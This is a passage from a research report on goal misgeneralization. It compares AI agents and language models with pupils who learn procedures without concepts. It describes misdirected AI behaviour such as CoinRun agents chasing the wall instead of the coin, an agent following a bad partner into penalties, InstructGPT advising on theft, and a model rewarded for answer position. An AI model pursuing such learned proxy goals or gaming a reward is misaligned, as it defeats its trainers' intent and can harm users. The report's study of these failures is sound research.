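# Fragmented Procedures versus Unified Concepts as a Source of Goal Misgeneralization

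## Two ways of having learned a task, and what goal misgeneralization is

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system behaves as its trainers intend during training but competently pursues something else in a new kind of situation. Researchers have produced this failure on purpose in video games and language models, but they cannot yet reliably predict which systems will show it. One possible predictor comes from mathematics education, where researchers have long distinguished knowing the steps of a method from knowing why they work.

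A pupil might subtract column by column, always taking the smaller digit from the larger. On 58 − 17 the pupil correctly writes 41. On 52 − 17 the pupil takes 2 from 7 and writes 45, but the answer is 35. This procedure gives the right answer whenever no borrowing is needed, so a page of correct answers doesn't prove that the pupil can subtract. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, listed this error among dozens of systematic ones, which they called bugs. They counted an error as systematic if some procedure reproduced the pupil's wrong answers digit for digit. The smaller-from-larger bug is common. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, drew on the work of 1,147 pupils in grades 2 to 5. In a table of the bugs that at least one of three theories could explain, this one occurred 115 times and the next most frequent 64 times.

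Procedural knowledge is knowing the steps that solve a type of problem. Conceptual knowledge is knowing the general principles that explain why the steps work and when they apply. VanLehn illustrated the difference with the example of making gravy. A novice cook knows which ingredients go in and in what order, while an expert knows that certain steps make a flour-based thickener and can therefore switch to cornstarch when the flour runs out. *Not a One-Way Street* (Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star, 2015), a review of the classroom evidence, adds that procedural knowledge often grows out of practice and so stays close to the problem types practiced. It also finds that each kind of knowledge helps the other grow, so pupils shouldn't be sorted into those who have one kind and those who have the other.

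VanLehn's explanation of the bugs bears most directly on AI. He argued that pupils learn arithmetic mainly by generalizing from worked examples, and that almost always more than one rule fits the examples. The textbooks he studied introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the column next to the units is also the leftmost column. Some pupils settle on "borrow from the leftmost column," which fits every example they have seen. On 733 − 216, an example in Brown and VanLehn's catalogue, they write 427 instead of 517.

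### Training, reward and distribution shift

The models in this report are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers step by step so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers give a partly trained model further training on examples of the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happened, and training makes higher-reward behavior more likely. Researchers call such a model an agent and its way of choosing actions a policy. Today's leading systems go through several stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list pre-training on large amounts of data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from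 human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The adjustable numbers start at random values set by the seed. Two runs that differ only in seed can reach the same training score by learning different solutions. This does no harm until there is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of the numbers both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on random effects, such as the starting values, and on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a given architecture and training method to favor some solutions. You can't tell them apart by their training scores. Similarly, a pupil who borrows from the neighboring column and one who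 borrows from the leftmost column give the same answers to two-column subtraction problems, but can give different answers to three-column ones.

### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated goal misgeneralization experimentally and defined it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Trainers reward an agent according to a function R, the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different function, R′.

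"Appears to optimize" needs a test, and theirs compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. One explanation treats the system as an agent with an aim, and averages over possible aims:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior weight on each candidate reward function. The other explanation treats the system as a device, a fixed mapping from observations to actions with no aim behind it, and p_dev(τ) is the same kind of average, taken over devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for paths that headed straight to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that imitated a memorized route and wandered at random when the starting point moved. The test works in a small grid, but its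 inventors concede that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, and in practice researchers mostly judge by watching what the system does.

Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the model must also be able to pursue the intended goal in the new situation. They count a model as capable of a task if prompting or brief fine-tuning is enough to make it do the task well. If an agent ran skillfully to the wrong place, and neither prompting nor brief fine-tuning could send it to the right one, it would fit the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

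Both definitions concern behavior. Shah and colleagues state that a model can qualify without any internal representation of a goal. The distinction between one concept and many procedures concerns the model's internals, so a study that connects the two has to measure both behavior and internals.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on an almost unlimited number of them and cannot succeed by memorizing a few.

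Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which always sat against a wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was then moved to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The result held across several seeds. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents did far better. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

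An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this baseline on 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of them, and their conventionally trained agent got it in 59.13%. They attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and showed it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's reward hardly changed. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI, which formed two guesses about the true reward and let a person choose between them. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A single bit of human feedback evidently helps, though the word "solving"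 in the paper's title is generous for a method tested on one game.

The agent had learned something other than "get the coin", but "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The agent also had a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and steers the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The two parts shared a visual network but had learned different substitutes for the same goal. This is an early hint that "the goal" of a trained model may not be a single thing.

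The same structure appears in systems newer than CoinRun. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions for which the right answer is always option A. Every label is correct, but the model learns to choose answers by position.

Predicting which goal an agent will learn has proved harder than showing that it can learn the wrong one. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young trained 108 agents on colored shapes, tested them on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape generally influenced choices more than color did. The agents' choices were fairly orderly, since a single score per object predicted the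 more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted through a later one. Brown and Young used such regularities to build a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without examining the finished network.

### Two failures that look similar

In a capability failure, the model can no longer do the task at all in a new situation. Shah and colleagues showed both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in the same agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even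 though its inputs included its past rewards. This misdirected agent did worse than one acting at random, which is the main reason researchers treat goal misgeneralization as the more dangerous failure.

A badly specified reward is also a different fault. The trainers make the mistake of rewarding something other than what they want, and the model scores well by doing what they rewarded. If the CoinRun designers had rewarded touching the wall, an agent that ran to the wall would have scored well. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the model scores badly on it once the situation changes.

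Outside games, it is harder to tell goal misgeneralization from faulty feedback. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fit the training data as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating answers during training were told to put helpfulness first. They may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations.

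### The hypothesis

Suppose two models score equally well in training. One contains a unified concept, a single internal computation of a rule that is reused wherever the rule applies. The other contains fragmented procedures, separate internal solutions that each handle part of the inputs, with no shared computation of the rule that unites them. The hypothesis is that a model with a unified concept of the intended rule will keep pursuing the intended goal across a wider range of new situations, because it treats a new input under the rule the same way as every earlier one. In a fragmented model, each procedure responds to whatever features distinguished its share of the training data, so a new input may have features that match the wrong procedure or none at all.

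This hypothesis is informative only if researchers can measure unity inside the network, using training inputs alone, and then test whether it predicts behavior on other inputs. Measuring unity this way is hard, but if unity just meant computing the intended rule on all possible inputs, the hypothesis would be true by definition.

The word "concept" can also mislead, because saying that a pupil has the concept of subtraction implies that the pupil has it right. Whether a model has learned one thing or many is a separate question from whether it has learned the intended thing. The distinction applies even to the pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger, who lacks the concept of subtraction but has a unified rule, applied to every column of every exercise.

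The table below crosses the two questions. It is only a sorting device, and its entries are expectations rather than findings.

| | What the model learned is intended | What the model learned is unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified concept** | The goal carries over wherever the rule applies. Remaining failures are capability failures, for instance on inputs too long or too strange to process. | Goal misgeneralization, consistent across all situations where the learned goal and the intended one differ. |
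| **Fragmented procedures** | Each piece does what the trainers want on its own share of the inputs. New inputs fall into gaps (capability failure) or trigger the wrong piece (possibly goal misgeneralization). | Uneven results: misdirected competence in some situations, breakdown in others, and now and then the right behavior by luck. |

Judged by its behavior, the CoinRun agent belongs in the upper right, because passing through the wall 114 times out of 114 looks like following one rule. But a collection of local habits that each end in a step to the right could produce much the same behavior, and the disagreement between actor and critic is also a reason not to be too confident in this classification.

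The lower row may contain only capability failures. Goal misgeneralization requires competent, directed behavior, and a fragmented model given an input that none of its procedures covers will more likely produce an error than coherently pursue a different goal. Langosco and colleagues list training diverse enough to build robust capabilities as a precondition for goal misgeneralization; without it, agents tend to memorize action sequences that break under a distribution shift. If most fragmented models are brittle in this way, fragmentation would help predict when a model stops working but would be of little use for predicting which goal it pursues.

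In one example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and, after being told, answered 8. It could still ask questions and add correctly, but its question no longer served a purpose. This resembles a pupil who carries out a step without knowing what it is for. However, the behavior could equally come from one mistaken rule, "always ask something before answering," and the dialogues alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

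## What mathematics education found about procedures learned without their concept

Mathematics educators have long worried about pupils who carry out a step without knowing what it is for. *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Skemp, 1976) is an influential account of this problem, and its two terms came from Stieg Mellin-Olsen of Bergen University. Relational understanding means knowing both what to do and why, while instrumental understanding means having a rule and being able to use it, or "rules without reasons." Skemp had not regarded the latter as understanding at all until he realized that many pupils and teachers meant exactly this by the word.

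Skemp's examples come from classrooms. A student teacher asked some children for the area of a field 20 centimeters by 15 yards. They answered 300 square centimeters, and when he asked why not square yards, they said area is always in square centimeters. A boy had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the decimal points, multiplying, and then placing a point so that the answer had as many decimal digits as the two numbers combined. He used the same method for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, which is 8. He had also learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the two known angles and subtracting the sum from 180°. After ten correct answers he moved on to exterior angles, used the same method, and got the next five wrong. Skemp did not think the boy was stupid. The boy was extending what he knew to the next problem and had no way to tell that it no longer applied.

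Skemp compared the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. When he first visited a town, he learned a few fixed routes, such as the way from his lodgings to a colleague's office. A visitor who knows only such routes is lost after one wrong turn. Later Skemp explored until he had a mental map that let him work out a route between any two places on it and recover from mistakes. Someone watching him walk from one place to another could hardly have told whether he was following a fixed route or using his map. He thought examiners were in a similar position, because a pupil's written answers are weak evidence of how the pupil reached them. He recommended talking with the pupil instead.

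The essay makes its case by argument, without an experiment, and Skemp admitted that one of his other analogies was heavily biased toward his own side. But he also acknowledged the advantages that make rules without reasons so common. Such rules are usually easier to learn, quickly produce a page of right answers, and are often faster and more reliable to use, so even mathematicians who understand the reasons often work this way.

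Hiebert and Lefevre (1986), in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge in Mathematics*, distinguished conceptual from procedural knowledge in the terms that most later researchers use. They described conceptual knowledge as a connected web in which the links matter as much as the facts they join, so no isolated fact counts as conceptual. They described procedural knowledge as covering the symbols of mathematics and the step-by-step rules for working with them. Their web is a looser idea than a unified concept in a neural network, because a web can connect many separate pieces.

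### When a procedure meets a case it does not cover

Brown and VanLehn wanted to explain why pupils make certain systematic errors in subtraction and not others. In their theory, a pupil with an incomplete procedure eventually reaches an impasse, a step the pupil believes is impossible. The pupil then improvises a repair, perhaps by skipping the step or doing it somewhere else, and carries on, whereas a computer program would typically stop.

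VanLehn gave the example of a pupil who can borrow, but has not yet learned to borrow from a zero. On 305 − 109, which is 196, the pupil needs to take one from the zero in the tens column and can't. A pupil who skips that step writes 206, and one who takes it from the 3 instead writes 106. Both errors come from the same gap in knowledge, though they look like two different mistaken beliefs. While that gap remains, the same pupil may switch from one error to the other between tests, or even between columns of one problem. VanLehn concluded that the faulty procedure an observer infers from the answers may exist only in the observer's mind.

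This theory also allows two explanations for the pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger. The pupil may have a single rule for all columns, or may subtract normally and swap the digits as a patch only when the top one is too small. Both procedures produce the same answer to every problem, so even a complete record of the pupil's answers would not show which one the pupil uses.

Other errors come from gaps in the examples. Some pupils borrow even when the two digits in a column are equal. VanLehn found that the textbooks seldom contained such columns and that the teachers' guides never singled them out. Pupils had seen that they must borrow when the top digit is smaller and must not when it is larger, but they had to guess what to do when the digits were equal, and some guessed wrong. The missing examples explain this error without any reference to how the pupil thinks in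 general, so narrow training can look like poor understanding.

Brown and VanLehn derived 33 procedures from their theory, and 21 of these matched errors among the 89 kinds they had observed. VanLehn's later version started from the examples in the curriculum and accounted for 25 of 76 observed kinds. It also predicted 7 errors so strange that he doubted any pupil would ever make them. These counts give rare and common errors equal weight. VanLehn estimated that a less strict theory of learning from examples could account for 85% of the observed kinds, although he warned that a theory with enough freedom can fit almost any data. Researchers who knew the curriculum and had an explicit model of learning still left about two thirds of the kinds of error unexplained, so predicting a network's errors from its training data may also be difficult.

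*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old, Benny, who appeared to make few errors and whose teacher regarded him as one of her best pupils in mathematics. Benny's class used Individually Prescribed Instruction, a program in which pupils studied alone, an aide checked their work against an answer key, and a score of 80% was enough to move on.

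Erlwanger's interviews revealed that Benny turned a fraction into a decimal by adding the top and bottom numbers and putting in a decimal point, so that 2/10 became 1.2. He gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4 and saw nothing wrong. In any calculation with decimals, he counted the decimal digits in all the numbers and put that many in the answer. This is right for multiplication, and he correctly gave .024 for .2 × .3 × .4, but it led him to write .07 for .3 + .4. He also had different rules for adding fractions with different denominators, and told Erlwanger, "In fractions we have 100 different kinds of rules." When the denominators were the same he added correctly, but when adding tenths to hundredths he added the tops and the bottoms, so that 6/10 + 20/100 made 26/110.

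Benny used one wrong rule to convert every fraction, but a patchwork of partly right rules to add them. A learner's approach can be unified in one topic and fragmented in another, so neither label fits Benny as a whole. The same caution presumably applies to a neural network trained on many tasks.

Benny was also marked wrong when his answer was equal to the one in the key but written differently, such as 2/4 for 1/2. He knew that these two were equal, and he concluded that answers which look different are often the same. He could therefore believe both that 2 + .8 is 1.0 and that 2 + 8/10 is 2 8/10, since he thought the answers differed only according to the key. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match, a process he called "a wild goose chase."

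Among the pupils discussed here, Benny comes closest to having the wrong goal and not just the wrong method, because part of his effort went into matching the answer key. But the key did reject correct answers, so faulty feedback explains some of that effort. Benny is also only one pupil, and Erlwanger blamed the program more than he blamed Benny.

### Experiments that taught the concept or the procedure

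Cases like these suggest that the missing concept causes the errors, but they don't prove it, because pupils who understand more may also differ in other ways. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (*Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, 1999) therefore randomly assigned children to different lessons, using problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. A child who understands that the two sides must be equal writes 9. Many children take the equal sign as an instruction to add, so they add every number and write 15, or stop at the equal sign and write 12.

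Of 86 fourth and fifth graders, 59 got both problems wrong on a short screening test. The researchers set aside 11 of these children, who solved a problem before receiving any lesson. Of the remaining 48, 17 received a lesson on the concept, 15 received a lesson on a procedure, and 16 formed a control group with no lesson. In the concept lesson, the experimenter explained that the numbers after the equal sign need to add up to the same amount as those before it, without showing how to solve a problem. In the procedure lesson, the experimenter pointed out the number that appears on both sides and told the child to add the other two.

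Both lessons worked on problems of the same form, with 82% of the concept group and 93% of the procedure group using a correct method. The children in the concept group had mostly come up with their methods themselves. The next day the children tried ten problems that differed from these in small ways. Some had the blank immediately after the equal sign, some used multiplication, and some had no repeated number. On average, the concept group solved 5.9 of the ten, the procedure group 1.7 and the control group 2.7.

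Four control children solved all ten problems, while the other twelve averaged 0.25. The four probably resembled the children whom the researchers had set aside, and they raised the control group's score enough to make it look as if learning the procedure did harm. Without them, children who had a lesson did better than children who had none. The comparison between the two lessons is sounder, and the difference between them is statistically significant. The groups did equally well only on problems that changed nothing but the operation.

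Children in the procedure group seldom tried to adapt the new method to problems it didn't fit, for instance by adding two numbers when the third had no match on the other side. Such attempts made up fewer than 5% of trials. The children mostly went back to the wrong method they had used before the lesson, or picked up another common wrong one. They had learned a correct procedure for one kind of problem but kept their old habits for all the others.

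This was a small study in two suburban schools. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali noted that their concept lesson stayed close to the test problems and that the methods were simple enough for ten-year-olds to invent. A more abstract explanation or a harder procedure might not have produced the same result.

Rittle-Johnson and Alibali mention an earlier experiment by Perry in which children taught both the concept and a procedure handled new problems about as poorly as those taught only the procedure. *Improving conceptual and procedural knowledge* (2016) describes a larger randomized trial on the same topic, with 180 second graders. Some had two rounds of instruction on the concept, while others had a comparable amount divided between the concept and a procedure. Those taught only the concept retained more conceptual and procedural knowledge. It made no difference whether the instruction came before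 or after they tried problems. The trial covered a single lesson, so it doesn't show that teaching procedures is a waste of time over a school year.

Undergraduates in Hallinen, Sprague and colleagues (2021), *Finding formulas*, failed in the opposite way. They continued to use a procedure where it no longer applied. They had learned to find the perimeter of a row of identical polygons, each with s sides, when there are n of them:

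Perimeter = (s − 2)n + 2

Each polygon in the row shares two sides with its neighbors, except the two at the ends, which share one each. This is why the formula adds 2 at the end. For six squares the formula gives 14. The test then used two rows stacked together. Eight squares in two rows of four have a perimeter of 12, but a student who puts 4 sides and 8 squares into the old formula gets 18.

Hallinen and colleagues gave one group the formula to practice with, while another group searched for a formula before receiving the standard one. The table shows the percentage of each group that applied the old formula unchanged to the stacked figures. All these students had the formula in front of them during the test.

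| | Figure | Received the formula at once | Searched first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1**, formula without explanation | Eight squares | 78% | 39% |
| | Ten hexagons | 83% | 44% |
| **Experiment 2**, formula without explanation, diagrams provided | Eight squares | 68% | 21% |
| | Ten hexagons | 74% | 21% |
| **Experiment 3**, each step explained, equal study time | Eight squares | 28% | 29% |
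| | Ten hexagons | 39% | 23% |

In the third experiment, the researchers explained every step of the formula using a figure. The two groups then misapplied it at rates that did not differ significantly, so searching is evidently not essential. Connecting the formula to the shapes seems to matter more, and a good explanation can make that connection for many students. Searching also has a risk: eleven students in this experiment searched without finding an algebraic formula, and 55% of them later misapplied the standard one, though they may have been weaker at mathematics to begin with.

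The first experiment also included a version of the test without the formula. On that version, only 33% of the students who had practiced the formula misapplied it to the squares, compared with 28% of those who had searched. The rest mostly counted edges. So much of the effect depended on a prompt that showed students the old procedure and asked them to "use or adapt" it. A student who answers 18 has done the arithmetic correctly but found the wrong quantity. This resembles goal misgeneralization more than the equal-sign children's relapse does, though it is still a mistake about method.

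### Complications

Learning a procedure can improve understanding. In Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's study, about half of the children taught a procedure improved on each of two conceptual measures. One measure asked them to rate other pupils' methods, and they improved almost entirely by rating the method they had just learned more highly. When the researchers excluded that method, the average score fell slightly for these children but still rose for those taught the concept. The other measure asked directly about equality and the equal sign, and the gain there was real.

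So procedural and conceptual knowledge can support each other, as the review of classroom evidence in the previous section also concluded. The review found that researchers had rarely compared different orders of teaching and that there was little evidence for any one order. A pupil who starts with only procedures may therefore still learn the concept later in the school year, and a model may likewise change during training.

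A deeper objection is that fragments may not be a fault at all. In *Misconceptions Reconceived*, Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1993) argued against treating pupils' wrong ideas as defects that teachers should remove and replace. Most such ideas work in some contexts, and expertise grows as learners refine them, connect them and find out where each applies. Skilled students also keep many special-purpose methods. For example, a student can compare 5/11 with 4/7 by noticing that only 4/7 is more than a half, without looking for a common denominator. Good students know that this method doesn't work for many other pairs of fractions.

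The equal-sign experiment supports this view. On the transfer test, 29% of the children who had learned the concept used more than one correct method, while nobody in the procedure group did. Having many procedures is therefore not by itself a sign of fragmentation. Only the children who had learned the concept could tell which methods would work. Similarly, finding several separate mechanisms for one task inside a network does not settle whether it is fragmented, because that depends on what selects among them.

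Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether a pupil has the concept. In *Defining and Measuring Conceptual Knowledge in Mathematics*, Crooks and Alibali (2014) found that studies often leave conceptual knowledge undefined and measure it with widely varying tasks, which often don't fit the definitions the studies do give.

Of the 27 children who passed Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's screening test, only 30% could define the equal sign. In the first formula experiment, about four in five students could explain why the formula subtracts 2. That proportion was nearly the same for students who had searched and students who had only practiced, although the two groups misapplied the formula at different rates. The researchers asked for the explanation after the test, and they suspect that the question itself helped some students see the point. Even so, stating a reason and using it on a new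 problem are evidently different abilities. If a language model explains a rule correctly, that is no better evidence than a student's explanation that the model will apply the rule correctly to new problems.

VanLehn gave a stricter test to five adults who were competent at arithmetic, with nine tasks that required them to redesign a familiar procedure, for example to add from left to right. One adult could do none of the tasks, and the other four could do some but not all. Conceptual knowledge in this sense is a matter of degree, and many people do arithmetic competently with little of it.

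### What carries over to networks

If neural networks resemble pupils in the relevant ways, this research suggests that two networks that do equally well on familiar problems can differ greatly on problems that have changed form, and that the one with the concept will usually do better. A network without the concept may fall back on older habits, as the equal-sign children did, or keep applying the new procedure, as the undergraduates did. No experiment described here tested which conditions lead to which failure. Plausibly, learners overuse the procedure when a problem closely resembles the practiced one or the prompt displays the procedure, and return to older habits when the familiar cue is absent.

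Several assumptions behind the prediction hold for children but may fail for networks. The most obvious is that separate rules are hard to remember. Skemp granted that relational understanding gives a pupil more to learn, since the pupil must learn the connections as well as the rules. But he thought the result was easier to remember, because a pupil who sees how the areas of triangles, parallelograms and trapeziums relate to that of a rectangle remembers the rules as parts of a connected whole. A large network can store an enormous number of separate rules, so it may need a concept much less than a child does, unless its training method favors compact solutions.

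Repair theory also assumes that pupils notice when they are stuck. Brown and VanLehn suggested looking for a pause at the moment of repair. By contrast, a standard neural network performs the same sequence of operations on every input and produces an output each time, whether or not anything it has learned applies. Some models learn to express doubt, but this is an additional skill that their designers can't assume they will have.

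Children also come to a lesson with relevant knowledge. In the equal-sign study, 92% of those who failed the screening test could already say what it means for two amounts to be equal. A brief lesson then connected that idea to a symbol they misread. A network that starts from random numbers has no such idea. A language model trained on millions of pages may have one, and researchers have tried to teach such models mathematical concepts directly, but most training consists of examples and scores, not explanations. The large effect of a few sentences on ten-year-olds is therefore a poor guide to their effect as training data.

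Networks are easier to study than pupils in one respect, because researchers can examine and disable the parts of a network that produce an answer. Every researcher in this section had to infer what pupils knew from their answers, explanations and errors, and the smaller-from-larger pupil shows how little such evidence can establish.

Apart from Benny's pursuit of the answer key, this research concerns pupils' methods, not their aims. The child who writes 15 and the child who writes 9 are both trying to give the right answer, and once the first child understands the equal sign, they have no other reason to write 15. A network that competently pursues the wrong goal might already understand the task as well as its trainers do. Studies of pupils offer no evidence that understanding the task better would change such a network's goal.

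## How to tell whether a trained model has one concept or several procedures

A network's correct answers, like a pupil's, do not reveal which rule produced them. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in 1982, in an interpretation of Wittgenstein, with an example about addition. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now has to add 68 and 57. The person answers 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" the person may always have meant another function, which Kripke called "quus":

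x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, so nothing in that record makes 125 right and 5 wrong. A longer record would not help, because the skeptic can always redefine quus to differ from addition only beyond the largest number in it.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's skeptical argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. They conclude that success on those data, or on any finite test, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. Even if a trained model has a disposition that settles how it would answer new sums, they argue, one still has to find out whether that disposition is for plus or for quus. Designers can build in a bias toward the right rule. Transformers,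 the type of network behind today's language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but this doesn't show that they can learn one from examples. Theories of "learning in the limit" describe learners who revise a hypothesis when they meet a counterexample, but they assume that the words in the hypothesis keep the same meaning throughout, which the skeptic disputes. Kripke's own answer was that a community keeps its members to a rule by correcting them, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed list of past judgments.

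Kripke's objection to appealing to dispositions seems weaker for networks than for people. He asked what a speaker means, whereas anyone worried about goal misgeneralization wants to know what a network will do. Once training is over, a network with deterministic output has a definite response to 68 + 57, even if no one has ever given it that input. Researchers can't try every input, but they can examine the mechanisms that produce the responses.

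A wrong rule need not be a fragmented one, since a network could compute quus with a single mechanism.

### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. The table shows the percentage of sums that two of the models got exactly right. "Number features" means the researchers added an encoding of each number's value to the input and trained the model's internal activity to reflect digits and carries. "Marked columns" means the model also received each digit's position within its number.

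| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B**, plain text | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| **Llama-3.2-1B**, number features | 15 digits | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B**, plain text | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B**, number features | 20 digits | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
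| **Qwen3-0.6B**, marked columns | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

The researchers also used a probe, a simple formula fitted to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe recovered the last digit of the sum 12.7% of the time in the plain Llama model, where guessing would give 10%, and 84.8% of the time in the model with number features. But the model with number features still failed on almost every sum that was three or four digits longer than those in its training, so better representations of numbers did not make it extend the rule reliably.

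This collapse is weaker evidence of fragmented procedures than it looks. Barman and colleagues concede that longer sums test two abilities at once, representing a longer number and applying the procedure to it. A network with a unified addition rule would also fail if it lost track of the eighteenth digit. Marking the columns didn't show the network how to carry, but it helped more than anything else on the longest sums, so keeping track of position is probably a large part of the difficulty. The probe only covered numbers below 1,000, so it can't show whether fragmented procedures or lost position causes the failures on longer sums.

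Another of their experiments tests forming a rule separately from applying it. They paired each of 214 grade-school word problems with another that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model first writes a formula for Janet's income, (a − b − c)d. It then has to apply that formula to the laboratory's figures, where the correct answer is $3,485.

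When asked to solve the second problem of each pair directly, Qwen3-32B got 91.6% right and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72.0%. Two models that scored nearly the same on a standard test therefore differed by about 15 percentage points in forming and using a general rule.

Scores fell much further when the largest number in a problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had written 191 correct formulas, and it got 181 correct answers from them with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the large ones. Most of this drop came from difficulty multiplying and subtracting huge numbers, which the model had to do with its extended reasoning mode switched off. In a control experiment, it scored 45.3% when given the same values without having to use a formula, against 43.5% with one.

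### Testing behavior: explaining, using and building on a concept

Behavioral tests can reveal more if they include different kinds of question about the same concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

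An interpretation f sorts all possible statements and examples of a concept into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a "keystone" if every human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation still differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from the sham villages said to have been only facades.

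GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for this kind of inconsistency on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, first asking for a definition of each. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit one as asked. They were wrong about whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time (a score of 0.55, where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing).

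All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are poor estimates for current systems. The framework also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it, but the undergraduates who could explain the perimeter formula and still misapplied it are a counterexample. Writing a line that rhymes, scans and makes sense also takes more than knowing the rhyme scheme. The test shows that a model can explain a concept and still fail to use it, but not whether separate internal solutions cause the failure.

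Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, looked for consistency across a whole subject. Their starting point is knowledge space theory, in which a learner who has mastered a topic must also have mastered its prerequisites. They used 4,118 questions from a mathematics dataset that also records the answers of 18,066 students, and took the order of topics from New York State's teaching standards. For each question q that a learner answers correctly, they computed:

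PSR(q) = (prerequisite questions of q answered correctly) / (all prerequisite questions of q)

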